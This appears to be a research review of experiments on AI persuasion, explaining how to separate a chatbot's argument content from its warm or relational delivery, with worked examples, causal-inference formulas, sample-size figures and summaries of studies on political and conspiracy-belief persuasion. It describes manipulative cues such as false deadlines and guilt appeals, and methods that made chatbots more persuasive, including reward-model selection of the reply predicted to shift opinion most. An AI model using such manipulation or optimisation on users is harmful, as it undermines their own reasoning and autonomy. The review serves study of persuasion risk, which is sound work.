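# Separating argument content from relational delivery in experiments on AI persuasion

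## What content and delivery are, and why experiments mix them

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, then measure how far their stated opinions have moved. These conversations do change opinions, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots now change them more in text than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. It is less clear why, because most experiments change both what the chatbot argues and how it behaves while arguing.

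*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) prints one conversation from its experiments, about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbot introduced itself as an AI designed to persuade people on policy and asked for the participant's view. The participant opposed the policy. The chatbot said it understood, called this a common concern, and asked what lay behind it. The participant cited the cost and how many students the colleges have room for. The chatbot called these "valid worries", then said that studies show the policy boosts state economies, that California and Texas have seen net gains, and that many state colleges have unfilled places. The participant accepted the long-term benefits but not that they dealt with the immediate problems. The chatbot agreed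 that those problems "can't be ignored", gave another paragraph of reasons, and asked whether that helped. By then the chatbot had written about 300 words and the participant had written 42.

Suppose the participant came away a little more favourable to the policy. Nobody could tell why from the transcript. The claim about California and Texas could have persuaded them, but so could the pleasure of having their worry called valid, or the chatbot's air of certainty, even though it named none of the studies it referred to. Perhaps the amount of text wore them down. That pressure can be much heavier than it was here. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a chat could run to ten replies, and the chatbot typically took less than a second to produce each one. Or the participant may think of an AI as well-read and impartial, and would have dismissed the same words from a stranger.

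### Content and delivery

Argument content, or content for short, means the claims, evidence and reasons in a message, regardless of wording or manner. Delivery means everything about how that content reaches the listener, including tone, certainty, speed, length, repetition and who the speaker appears to be. Relational delivery is the part of delivery that signals a relationship between speaker and listener, through warmth, praise, empathy, persistence or apparent devotion. A rough test is to imagine an editor rewriting the message in a different tone. Whatever the editor has to keep is content, so the sentence about Texas is content and the thanks for sharing a concern is not.

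The test does not always separate content from delivery cleanly. The phrase "studies show" is partly content, because it makes a checkable claim that studies exist, and partly delivery, because it makes the sentence sound more certain. Length is even harder to separate. It counts as delivery, but cutting a 300-word reply to 50 words also removes some of its claims. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) uses an older scheme that divides message features into content, structure and style. The definition above counts both structure and style as delivery, along with features outside the text, such as the wait before a reply or the name on the chat window.

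### Persuasion and manipulation

People concerned with the ethics of AI persuasion care about a different distinction, between rational persuasion and manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts both as persuasion, which it defines as influence that shapes a belief or action and that the target can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation, but playing on someone's guilt can also be manipulative, even if it plants no false belief.

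Researchers define "persuasion" differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for changing minds with reasons that people can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. A wider definition that includes manipulation is more convenient for describing experiments, because a shift on an attitude scale doesn't show how the chatbot produced it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because manipulative cues, honest arguments, or both may have moved people.

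Either content or delivery can be manipulative. An invented statistic is content, but it is manipulative because it misrepresents information. Of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for in a model's replies, several consist largely of claims: a false promise, a false deadline, and the assertion that everyone else already agrees. Presenting weak evidence in a confident tone is manipulative delivery, because it misrepresents the evidence even if each sentence is true. But a chatbot's delivery can also be friendly, as when it thanks someone for explaining their view, without misleading them or weakening their reasoning.

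Real messages mix content and delivery. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. If the client starts exercising, they may not know which of the two persuaded them.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a randomized survey experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) followed a typical procedure with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. A participant passes a short writing test, reads a consent form which mentions that a conversation with an AI may follow, and gives some basic personal details. The software picks a political issue at random. The participant rates their agreement with three statements about it, each from 0 to 100, and explains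 their view in a text box. The software also randomly assigns them to a control group or to a chatbot that tries to persuade them. A prompt gives the chatbot a side to argue and, often, a strategy. The chat lasts two to ten turns; the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, the participant rates the same statements again.

The persuasive effect is the average second rating in the chat group minus the average second rating in the control group, in percentage points (pp) of the scale. The initial rating makes the estimate more precise. Suppose both groups start at 40, and the chat group ends at 52 and the control group at 43. The effect is 9 pp, not 12, because the control group's ratings rose 3 pp without anyone arguing with them. People in that group may have had second thoughts, or read the statements more carefully the second time.

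The meaning of a measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI about a non-political topic, so their estimate excludes any effect of simply chatting with an AI. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video or a blank page, so their estimate includes any such effect. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs turn over information cards that favored one side, so their estimate is the chatbot's effect beyond that of a slanted text. Even the non-political chat doesn't separate content from delivery, because a pleasant chatbot that talks about gardening isn't arguing for a position that its pleasantness could make more persuasive.

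Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) point out in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that all these designs measure only how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place, which seldom happens in ordinary use.

### Why the result belongs to the whole bundle

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the researcher can say that the chat caused the difference. But the researcher assigned the whole chat, so the difference shows the effect of the whole chat. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) makes the general point that analysts can usually randomize only texts, while they want to study a feature of the text that they cannot set directly.

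Comparing two chatbots, one with an instruction to be warm and one without, looks like the remedy. Often it only moves the problem down a level. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) sets it out in symbols. A reader takes from a text the feature under study, call it T, and everything else about the text, call it Z. Here T is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a neutral one, and Z covers the reply's claims, length and clarity. Both affect the reader's answer, Y. The researcher wants the effect of T with Z held fixed. But the warm replies come with their own other attributes, Z₁, and the neutral replies with Z₀. Write Y(t, z) for the answer a reader would give to a reply with warmth t and other attributes z, and E for the average over readers. Then the difference between the groups is

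E[Y(1, Z₁)] − E[Y(0, Z₀)] = {E[Y(1, Z₁)] − E[Y(0, Z₁)]} + {E[Y(0, Z₁)] − E[Y(0, Z₀)]}

The left-hand bracket is the effect of warmth, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of everything else that changed when the researcher asked for warmth. The experiment measures only their sum. If the warm chatbot also made fewer claims, the two effects may have opposite signs, and warmth can appear to have no effect even though it made the chatbot more persuasive.

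Content and delivery are hard to separate in practice as well as in theory. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told models to rely on facts, the models they found most persuasive made more checkable claims, but a smaller share of those claims were accurate. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, it also made fewer claims, and participants felt less understood. Chen and colleagues suspect that forbidding a model to use facts, as one earlier experiment did, may make it worse at conversation generally. Marusich and colleagues kept word counts similar across their neutral and persuasive prompts but still found exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme version, so they say it was not a "pure" manipulation of persuasiveness. Some designs separate the two better. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the tone while keeping the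 counterarguments identical.

Another approach is to measure the strategies after the conversations have taken place. Chen and colleagues had a model score 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies, then checked which scores went with larger changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring one's state representative, had the strongest association. Each extra point went with 0.38 of a point more movement on a five-point attitude scale. But a chatbot may well suggest ringing the representative because the participant has already come round, so this result doesn't show that calls to action persuade. The researchers give this warning themselves and treat the figures as associations only.

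The effect may not divide into fixed shares for content and delivery. Suppose arguments in a flat tone move people 6 percentage points, warmth without arguments moves them 0, and the two together move them 9. The extra 3 points are an interaction, the amount by which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Crediting them to either the warmth or the arguments would be arbitrary, since they disappear if either is removed.

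### Careful thought and cues

In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking a message through. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) starts from the observation that people are more likely to do this in some situations than in others. People who take the central route weigh the arguments, while those who take the peripheral route go by cues such as the speaker's likeability or apparent expertise. Which route they take depends on their motivation and ability to think the message through, which in turn depend on factors such as personal relevance, prior knowledge and complexity (*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, 2025). For example, a participant whose child is applying to a Texas college has a reason to ask whether the claim about Texas is true, while someone taking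 part for the fee may notice only that the chatbot was polite and seemed to know a lot.

The model also predicts how long attitude change lasts. *Central and Peripheral Routes*, an early paper on the theory, postulates that change by the central route is relatively enduring and predicts behaviour. Change that rests on cues should fade sooner. If this holds for chatbots, a follow-up survey some months later could help show whether people were persuaded by the central route or by cues.

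The central and peripheral routes describe what goes on in the listener, so inferring them from the messages alone seems hasty. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) does this when it places AI persuasion mainly on the central route, because models tend to use logic and evidence, and human persuasion nearer the peripheral one, because people tend to use emotion and social pressure. (Compliments were about equally common in both.) A listener can treat even an argument as a peripheral cue. Someone faced with thirty claims in ten minutes may check none of them and conclude that a case with so much support must be strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this among the possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Delivery can also prompt careful thought. A chatbot that says at the start that it means to persuade, as the one in the tuition chat did, may put people on their guard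 and make them read its arguments more critically.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues thought that long, rapid messages might leave people less chance to evaluate and counter the claims. If so, the effect of AI should have faded faster than the effect of human persuaders. When they asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect had shrunk to 14% of its original size and the human effect to 5%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did. Participants may have thought harder about the fast messages than one would expect, or cue-based change may last longer than the model predicts, at least in this setting, but durability alone isn't enough to tell which.

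So it is still unknown which claims, which parts of the delivery, and which combinations of them change people's minds when they talk to a chatbot. A safety evaluator, who tests models for dangerous abilities, must also decide which of these to count. A large persuasive effect may come from true reasons that people were free to check and reject. Akbulut and colleagues would count appeals to guilt as a harm even if they persuaded nobody, because of what such appeals are meant to do. Some of the effect may also come from settings that a product designer can quickly change, like the delay before a reply, and it is doubtful that a test of the model should attribute that part to the model.

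## How an experiment can change the delivery and keep the argument

To find out how much of a chatbot's effect comes from its arguments and how much from its manner, an experimenter can vary the two separately. Write Y(a, d) for the average attitude of people who met argument a in delivery d, in percentage points above the control group. Let a be 0 for a weak argument and 1 for a strong one, and let d be 0 for a neutral delivery and 1 for a warm one. Many experiments in effect compare Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 0), a persuader with both advantages against a persuader with neither. That bundled effect has three parts:

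Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)]

The first bracket is the content effect, the second is the delivery effect, and the third is their interaction. Here is an invented example:

| | Neutral delivery | Warm delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Weak argument | 4 | 6 |
| Strong argument | 9 | 10 |

The bundled effect is 10 − 4 = 6. It combines a content effect of 5, a delivery effect of 2 and an interaction of −1. The interaction is negative because warmth adds 2 points to the weak argument but only 1 to the strong one. That could happen if warmth mainly helps people overlook the flaws in a weak argument.

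Even with all four numbers, there is more than one right answer to how much warmth adds. It adds 2 points to the weak argument, 1 to the strong one, and 1.5 on average. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) defines the effect of a text feature as an average of this kind, weighted by how common the other features are. If real chatbots mostly make strong arguments, the relevant average is close to 1. Averaging assigns half of the interaction to argument and half to warmth, so their averages (4.5 and 1.5) add up to exactly 6, as if there were no interaction.

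The same layout works for other pairs of factors, such as warmth and whether the chatbot has personal details about the user. But it only works if the strong argument is the same in both columns, which is hard to arrange.

### Seven techniques

Scripts give the tightest control. Researchers write the arguments in advance, put them in a template and change only the sentences around them, so the claims match word for word across conditions. The warm version might begin by thanking the participant, for example, while the neutral version starts with the first reason. But scripted messages can't respond to what a participant says, and the result may hold only for the specific sentences used. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles in two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments, and found that 97% of the 29 survey experiments among them had just one text per condition. They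 recommend using many versions per condition so that the quirks of any one wording average out. Language models have made these versions much easier to produce.

Word substitution changes single words, such as "proves" to "suggests", and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Anyone can check exactly what changed, and *The Confounder Trap* points out that a writer can act on the result by choosing different words. The technique suits features that depend on particular words, such as hedging, but warmth mostly doesn't depend on them. Substitution can also change the argument, because a sentence with "suggests" makes a weaker claim than the same sentence with "proves".

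Researchers can also have one model draft a neutral reply and another rewrite it in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep every claim. Unlike a script, this works in a live conversation. The rewriter may still drop a caveat or soften a criticism. A larger problem is that the warmer tone can change what the participant says next. Someone whom the chatbot has just thanked for their honesty may say more about their worries, and the next draft will then respond to those worries. The content of the conversations can therefore differ between the warm and neutral groups even if every rewrite keeps all the claims in its draft.

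The most common technique is to tell the model how to behave. In *Recalibrating the Compass*, Peng and Yang (2025) are optimistic that prompts let researchers control emotional tone and moral framing systematically, which older methods struggled to do without making the message less clear. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, are more wary. A language model learns which words go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept can also change the concepts that usually accompany it. Their running example is an experiment with biographies of political candidates. Biographies with and without a military background may also differ in education, marital status and length, and a model that has learned from such texts may reproduce those differences when asked only for a veteran. Warm writing presumably also differs from other writing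 in several ways, perhaps with more questions and fewer statistics. Imai and Nakamura's view fits the evidence better, including the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues saw when they asked for facts.

Steering changes the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They pick a feature and turn it up while the model writes:

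z′ = z + α‖a‖

Here z is the feature's normal strength, ‖a‖ is the overall size of the model's activity at that moment, and α is a number the researcher sets to produce texts with a little of the feature or a lot of it. To find features that respond well, the researchers measured whether the concept grew in proportion to α, and had another model grade the texts from 0 to 3 for coherence. Features in the middle layers did best. In Gemma 2 9B, they scored almost four times as high for responsiveness as features in an early layer (1.71 against 0.44), with slightly lower coherence (2.41 against 2.59). Researchers have also used steering to make a chatbot more or less relationship-seeking. But Feldman and colleagues warn that steering is rarely "surgical" and probably disturbs related features.

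An experiment can limit the speed and length of replies without changing the model or its instructions. Adding a pause before each reply also keeps the wording the same, at least in the first turn, but a length limit removes claims as well as words.

### Changing only the label

The last technique is to show everyone the same message and change only its stated source. This rules out differences in the text, but the source label may still change readers' beliefs about other things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They extended an experiment in which participants read about a country developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. But the word "democracy" also affects people's beliefs about where the country is, so people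 who are less willing to attack a democracy may simply be less willing to attack a country they assume is in Europe.

Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence. It holds when people's beliefs about everything else in the scenario are the same under both labels. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the label itself can change those beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues expect people to infer whatever usually goes with the label in the real world. Someone who reads that a health message comes from a doctor, not an AI, may infer that the writer has seen many patients and could lose their licence for lying. The experiment would then measure the effect of those beliefs along with any reaction to AI as such.

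Researchers can check for this with placebo tests, which ask participants about features that the label should not affect. Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent it. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract didn't work. Stating background details helped with those details and closely related ones. A story in which chance decides the attribute tended to reduce all the differences, though it has its own problems. For an AI label, that might mean telling everyone that an expert wrote the message and that a coin toss decided whether an AI or a person would present it.

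Not every study needs to go this far. A company that wants to know what will happen if it labels its chatbot as an AI needs to measure the label's whole effect, including the effect of whatever people infer from it. Information equivalence matters when researchers want to explain why the label has that effect.

### Unintended content change

The warm chatbot described earlier also made fewer claims. This is an unintended content change, in which an instruction meant to alter only the delivery also alters the claims, length or clarity. Fong and Grimmer use an invented example to show how far this kind of problem can distort a result. In their example, negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout by 8 points. Negative and other advertisements also differ in how often they discuss policy, which affects turnout too, so a simple comparison of the people who saw each kind shows a reduction of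 10.7 points. Showing the advertisements to more people would not remove the extra 2.7 points, because the error comes from how the advertisements differ. The comparison is reliable only if the other features are equally common in both groups of texts or have no effect on the outcome. In two-thirds of the survey experiments Fong and Grimmer reviewed, another feature of the text might have produced the effect.

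Unlike most social data, a text contains every feature that could confound the comparison. Researchers can measure any feature they think of, so they can test directly for unintended changes in content.

Researchers can compare the arguments in two groups of replies by counting claims. A model, or a person who doesn't know which group a reply came from, lists the reply's checkable claims, and the researcher compares the averages. Word counts and readability scores, which are usually based on the length of words and sentences, take almost no effort and can show that the warm replies are longer or simpler. Equal counts don't guarantee equal arguments, however. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* gives the example of two biographies that both say a candidate served in the military, one of which adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. A coder who records only whether a biography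 mentions military service would treat them as the same. Using such codes requires that texts with the same codes produce the same response on average, a condition the paper calls sufficiency. Two replies with eight claims each could easily fail that condition.

Raters can catch differences in argument quality that the counts miss, if they are blind to the condition. Blinding them is hard because a rater who reads "thank you for being so open about this" can tell that the reply is warm, and may like its argument better as a result. It seems safer to reduce every reply to a bare list of claims and reasons and have raters judge the lists. Other raters can judge the full replies for warmth, to confirm that the delivery changed as intended.

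A test may find no significant difference in argument content only because it had too few transcripts. Suppose each extra claim adds 0.3 points of persuasion and the warm replies contain three fewer claims. The measured effect of warmth would then be 0.9 points too small, an error nearly half the size of the delivery effect in the invented example. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and collect enough transcripts to rule out one that large.

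Researchers also need to be careful about features they notice only when reading the conversations. If the persuaded participants seem to have heard more anecdotes, using the same conversations to test whether anecdotes persuade may just confirm a coincidence. The published version of *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* recommends splitting the data, looking for features in one part and testing them in the other.

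Some kinds of delivery may not be separable from content. Imai and Nakamura's method requires that researchers could, in principle, change the feature under study without changing anything else that affects the reader. Politeness probably meets this condition. Sympathy for a particular misfortune may not, because a chatbot can't say it is sorry that someone's daughter lost her college place without mentioning that she lost it. To test whether a feature meets the condition in practice, Imai and Nakamura suggest asking a person or a model to change only that feature of a text.

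### Why adjusting afterwards doesn't repair it

When the warm replies turn out to be longer, many researchers would control for length in the analysis, which can create a difference in content between the groups. Suppose the replies in both groups contain 120 words of argument, so the arguments already match, and the warm ones add 30 words of thanks and sympathy. Controlling for length in effect compares a 150-word warm reply with a 150-word neutral reply that is all argument. The neutral reply then has 30 more words of argument, so warmth will look less persuasive than it is.

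Length also depends on the participant. Suppose a chatbot writes more to people who raise more objections, and warmth makes people object less. Then a warm conversation that runs as long as a neutral one probably involves a more stubborn person, so comparing the two mixes the effect of warmth with the effect of stubbornness. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) describes the general problem that controlling for a text that carries the treatment produces post-treatment bias. Fong and Grimmer likewise advise against adjusting for features that the treatment causes.

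A researcher might instead adjust for the whole text at once, by converting each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing warm and neutral replies with similar embeddings. But the embedding of a warm reply also reflects its warmth, so there may be no similar neutral replies. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve in telling warm replies from neutral ones by their embeddings. *The Confounder Trap* proves that the share of replies whose probability of being warm, given the embedding, lies between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. If R is 1%, at most 10% of replies have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The remaining replies, at least 90% of the total, have very few similar replies in the other tone to be compared with.

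Statisticians have several partial remedies. *The Confounder Trap* removes the words that define the treatment before it builds the embedding, which works well for a known list of words but less well for something as diffuse as warmth. Feldman and colleagues remove information about the treatment from the embedding itself. Imai and Nakamura generate the texts with an open model so they can read its internal representation of each text, then train a neural network to extract only what helps predict people's responses beyond the treatment. But it is easy to remove too much. If warm replies contain fewer claims, the number of claims helps predict warmth, and erasing everything that predicts warmth also erases the claims the researcher wanted to adjust for.

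Mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as feeling understood. Its evidence is weak because researchers randomly assign the chatbot but not the feeling. People who were already inclined to agree may both feel better understood and change their views more. The feeling will then appear to explain part of the persuasion even if it has no effect. Mediation analysis is even harder to apply to features of the text because, as Fong and Grimmer explain, everyone who reads a given text gets the same features, and nobody can read the same text both with and without the treatment.

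Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose that researchers control the intermediate step directly, by providing or withholding the information through which a treatment might work. This requires weaker assumptions than the usual approaches. If a warm chatbot might be more persuasive because it mentions different facts, researchers could give everyone the same facts before the chat and measure how much of its advantage remains.

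### How many people it takes

Crossing two factors takes a lot of participants, especially if the interaction is of interest. Suppose that attitudes on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation, σ, of 25 points, and that the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ points at the usual 5% significance level. The main effect of warmth compares the two warm groups with the two neutral groups, and the total number of people needed is

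N = 4 × 2.8² × σ²/δ²

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A 2-point main effect needs about 4,900 people. An interaction is a difference between two differences, each measured on only half the participants, so its variance is four times as large. Detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 19,600 people.

Asking for people's attitudes before the chat greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If the ratings before and after the chat correlate at 0.8, the earlier ones explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the later ones. The researcher then needs only 36% as many people, or about 1,760 for the main effect and 7,060 for the interaction.

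The interaction in the invented example was only 1 point. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, so detecting this interaction would take about 28,200 people with the earlier ratings and 78,400 without them. The larger number is slightly more than took part in the entire study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. An experiment with two thousand participants that finds no interaction between warmth and argument therefore provides very little evidence about whether one exists.

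### An experiment that checked its arguments

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tried to vary how GPT-4 persuaded people without varying what it argued. They ran two experiments in the United States, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. One group read a single generic message, and another read one tailored to their background, such as age, religion and party. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly, and a fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, a technique from therapy in which the interviewer asks questions that help people persuade themselves to change. The two control groups read or chatted about board games.

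Participants answered three policy questions before and after. The persuasive groups generally moved about 2.5 to 4 points further than the controls, although the motivational interview had no clear effect on views about immigration. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation, and the interview was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues had expected the effects to increase in that order. With a little over 300 people per group in each experiment, they estimate they could have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points, so smaller ones remain possible.

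To check that the content matched, they first converted everything GPT-4 wrote to each participant into an embedding and plotted the results in two dimensions. The texts formed a separate cluster for each of the four strategies, so the strategies did differ. Then they had GPT-4o summarize the core argument of each text in one sentence and plotted the embeddings of the summaries. The summaries overlapped heavily across strategies, and the main division was between liberal and conservative arguments. They concluded that the content was "largely the same" across strategies.

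This check goes further than most, but it is coarse. A one-sentence summary doesn't show how many claims a conversation contained or whether it backed them with evidence. It may state little more than the position GPT-4 was defending, which was bound to match across groups. The motivational interview is the clearest case, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to introduce no new arguments there, yet its summaries overlapped with those of groups that received many. The tailored messages raise a similar doubt. Tailoring was meant to find the strongest argument for each person, so if the arguments really were the same, the tailoring may not have changed much.

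The groups also differed in more than delivery. GPT-4 had the participant's background details in both kinds of conversation but not when it wrote the generic message, so comparing either conversation with that message mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of tailoring. Comparing the tailored message with the direct conversation is fairer, because GPT-4 had the details for both. The two were about equally persuasive, though a conversation can still contain more claims than a message.

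One result in Argyle and colleagues' paper suggests that the facts and claims differed across the groups, although Petrova (2026) reported in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, an article for the news site PsyPost, that they had "remained identical". In the schools experiment, only the two groups that had conversations came to respect their political opponents more. Argyle and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance of diversity in those conversations. That would explain the difference only if GPT-4 made the argument less often, or less forcefully, in the single messages.

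## Argument content: facts, number of claims and accuracy

Argyle and colleagues tried to keep a chatbot's arguments the same while changing how it delivered them. The opposite approach is to forbid the chatbot from using facts and arguments, let it persuade in any other way, and measure how much of its effect remains.

### Removing the facts

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 summarized each answer in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100, with an average of 82. They then had three rounds of chat with GPT-4, which in the standard version tried to talk them out of the theory by responding to their reasons. When they rated the sentence again, their confidence had fallen by 10.9 points.

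The researchers changed one thing at a time for seven other groups. Confidence fell by 9.1 points when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the chat as a debate. It fell by 11.6 when they told GPT-4 to inform people instead of persuading them, and by 13.8 when they told it to be as brief as possible. In two groups whose belief they measured differently, it fell by 10.3 and 13.3. None of these six falls differed detectably from the fall in the standard version. Confidence fell by only 3.8 points in the seventh group, where the prompt forbade counterevidence, alternative explanations and every kind of reasoning, although GPT-4 still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

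An earlier version of *Just the facts* called this a null effect, but in the 2026 version it is distinguishable from zero. Some of the effect may not be persuasion, because people who give a very high rating tend to give a slightly lower one the next time, and the first experiment had no control group to measure this drop. In the second experiment, which had 903 participants, the control group talked to GPT-5.2 about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, and their ratings dropped 1.4 points. If ratings in the first experiment would have dropped by the same amount without persuasion, GPT-4 without facts lowered them by about 2.4 points.

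*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison, made before elections in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100). A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. In one version, the researchers prompted the chatbot to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning. The table shows how far participants moved from their earlier rating toward the chatbot's candidate.

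| Chatbot's aim | Standard version | No facts or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Against a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| For Carney, Canada (Lin and colleagues) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| For Poilievre, Canada (Lin and colleagues) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| For Trzaskowski, Poland (Lin and colleagues) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| For Nawrocki, Poland (Lin and colleagues) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Without facts, the chatbot lost at least half of its effect in every case. Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after a chatbot argued for him without facts. Stated votes also changed in at least one case. The share of people who said they would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after the standard version and by 2.5 after the version without facts.

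Lin and colleagues tested two more versions in Poland, labelled "non-personalized" and "non-specific". Neither differed detectably from the standard version in its effect on people's stated first-round vote. But the margins of error were about six points either way, and the version without facts didn't differ detectably on that measure either.

### What else the ban changed

When GPT-4 was banned from using facts, it relied more on other persuasion strategies. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation on 16 such strategies, and found that GPT-4 told many more stories and drew many more analogies under the ban. It also encouraged empathy in 91% of its first messages, compared with 54% in the standard version, for example by asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Some of the lost persuasion may come from what replaced the facts. Someone who has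 carefully explained their reasons and gets an analogy in return may feel brushed off. However, rapport ratings were almost identical with and without the ban, so the ban doesn't seem to have made GPT-4 unfriendly.

The ban also removed several kinds of content at once. The average number of claims per conversation fell from 26 to 7, and the average number of specific empirical claims fell from 12.5 to fewer than one. GPT-4 almost stopped citing sources, and it couldn't point out gaps in a theory's logic. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that "facts" here stands for a set of features that occur together.

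In their other groups, GPT-4 still presented facts but was much less friendly. It scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport when it had to inform instead of persuade, and 1.1 lower when it had to be brief, yet it was about as persuasive. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found similar effects when participants believed they were talking to a human instead of a machine. In the second experiment of Costello and colleagues, a single message tailored to the person's reasons kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect.

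So warmth isn't necessary for a large effect on conspiracy beliefs, but it may still contribute. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. For the informing version, the margin of error includes a loss of up to 3.7 points, about a third of the standard effect.

### Adding facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead told models to use more facts. Their three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants were 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence. Three others asked for stories, evidence that other people agree, or the techniques of parliamentary debate. The moral reframing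 prompt asked the model to tie the position to the participant's own moral values, and the deep canvassing prompt asked it to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing. The eighth prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose.

The information prompt did best, with a persuasive effect of 10.60 pp against 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. The next best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 pp, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. These two strategies may still work when people use them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that they may suit an AI badly if participants see it as less empathic. Deep canvassing also uses several of at most ten turns for listening, which leaves fewer for arguments.

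Personalization made little difference to persuasion. The researchers gave models the participants' initial attitudes and reasons, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and used those details to select replies. On average, these methods added 0.43 percentage points, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. This is possibly because participants tell the chatbot what they think during the conversation, so even a chatbot without their details can respond to their concerns.

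Training helped much more. The researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.32 pp to the 7.3 pp effect of two open models from Meta's Llama family. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 pp to 9 pp, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 pp for models that commercial developers had already trained extensively. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no detectable gain. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in computing power. The difference was greater between two versions of GPT-4o that varied only in their later training, with an effect of 8.62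 pp for the August 2024 version and 11.76 pp for the March 2025 version.

### Random prompts and measured claims

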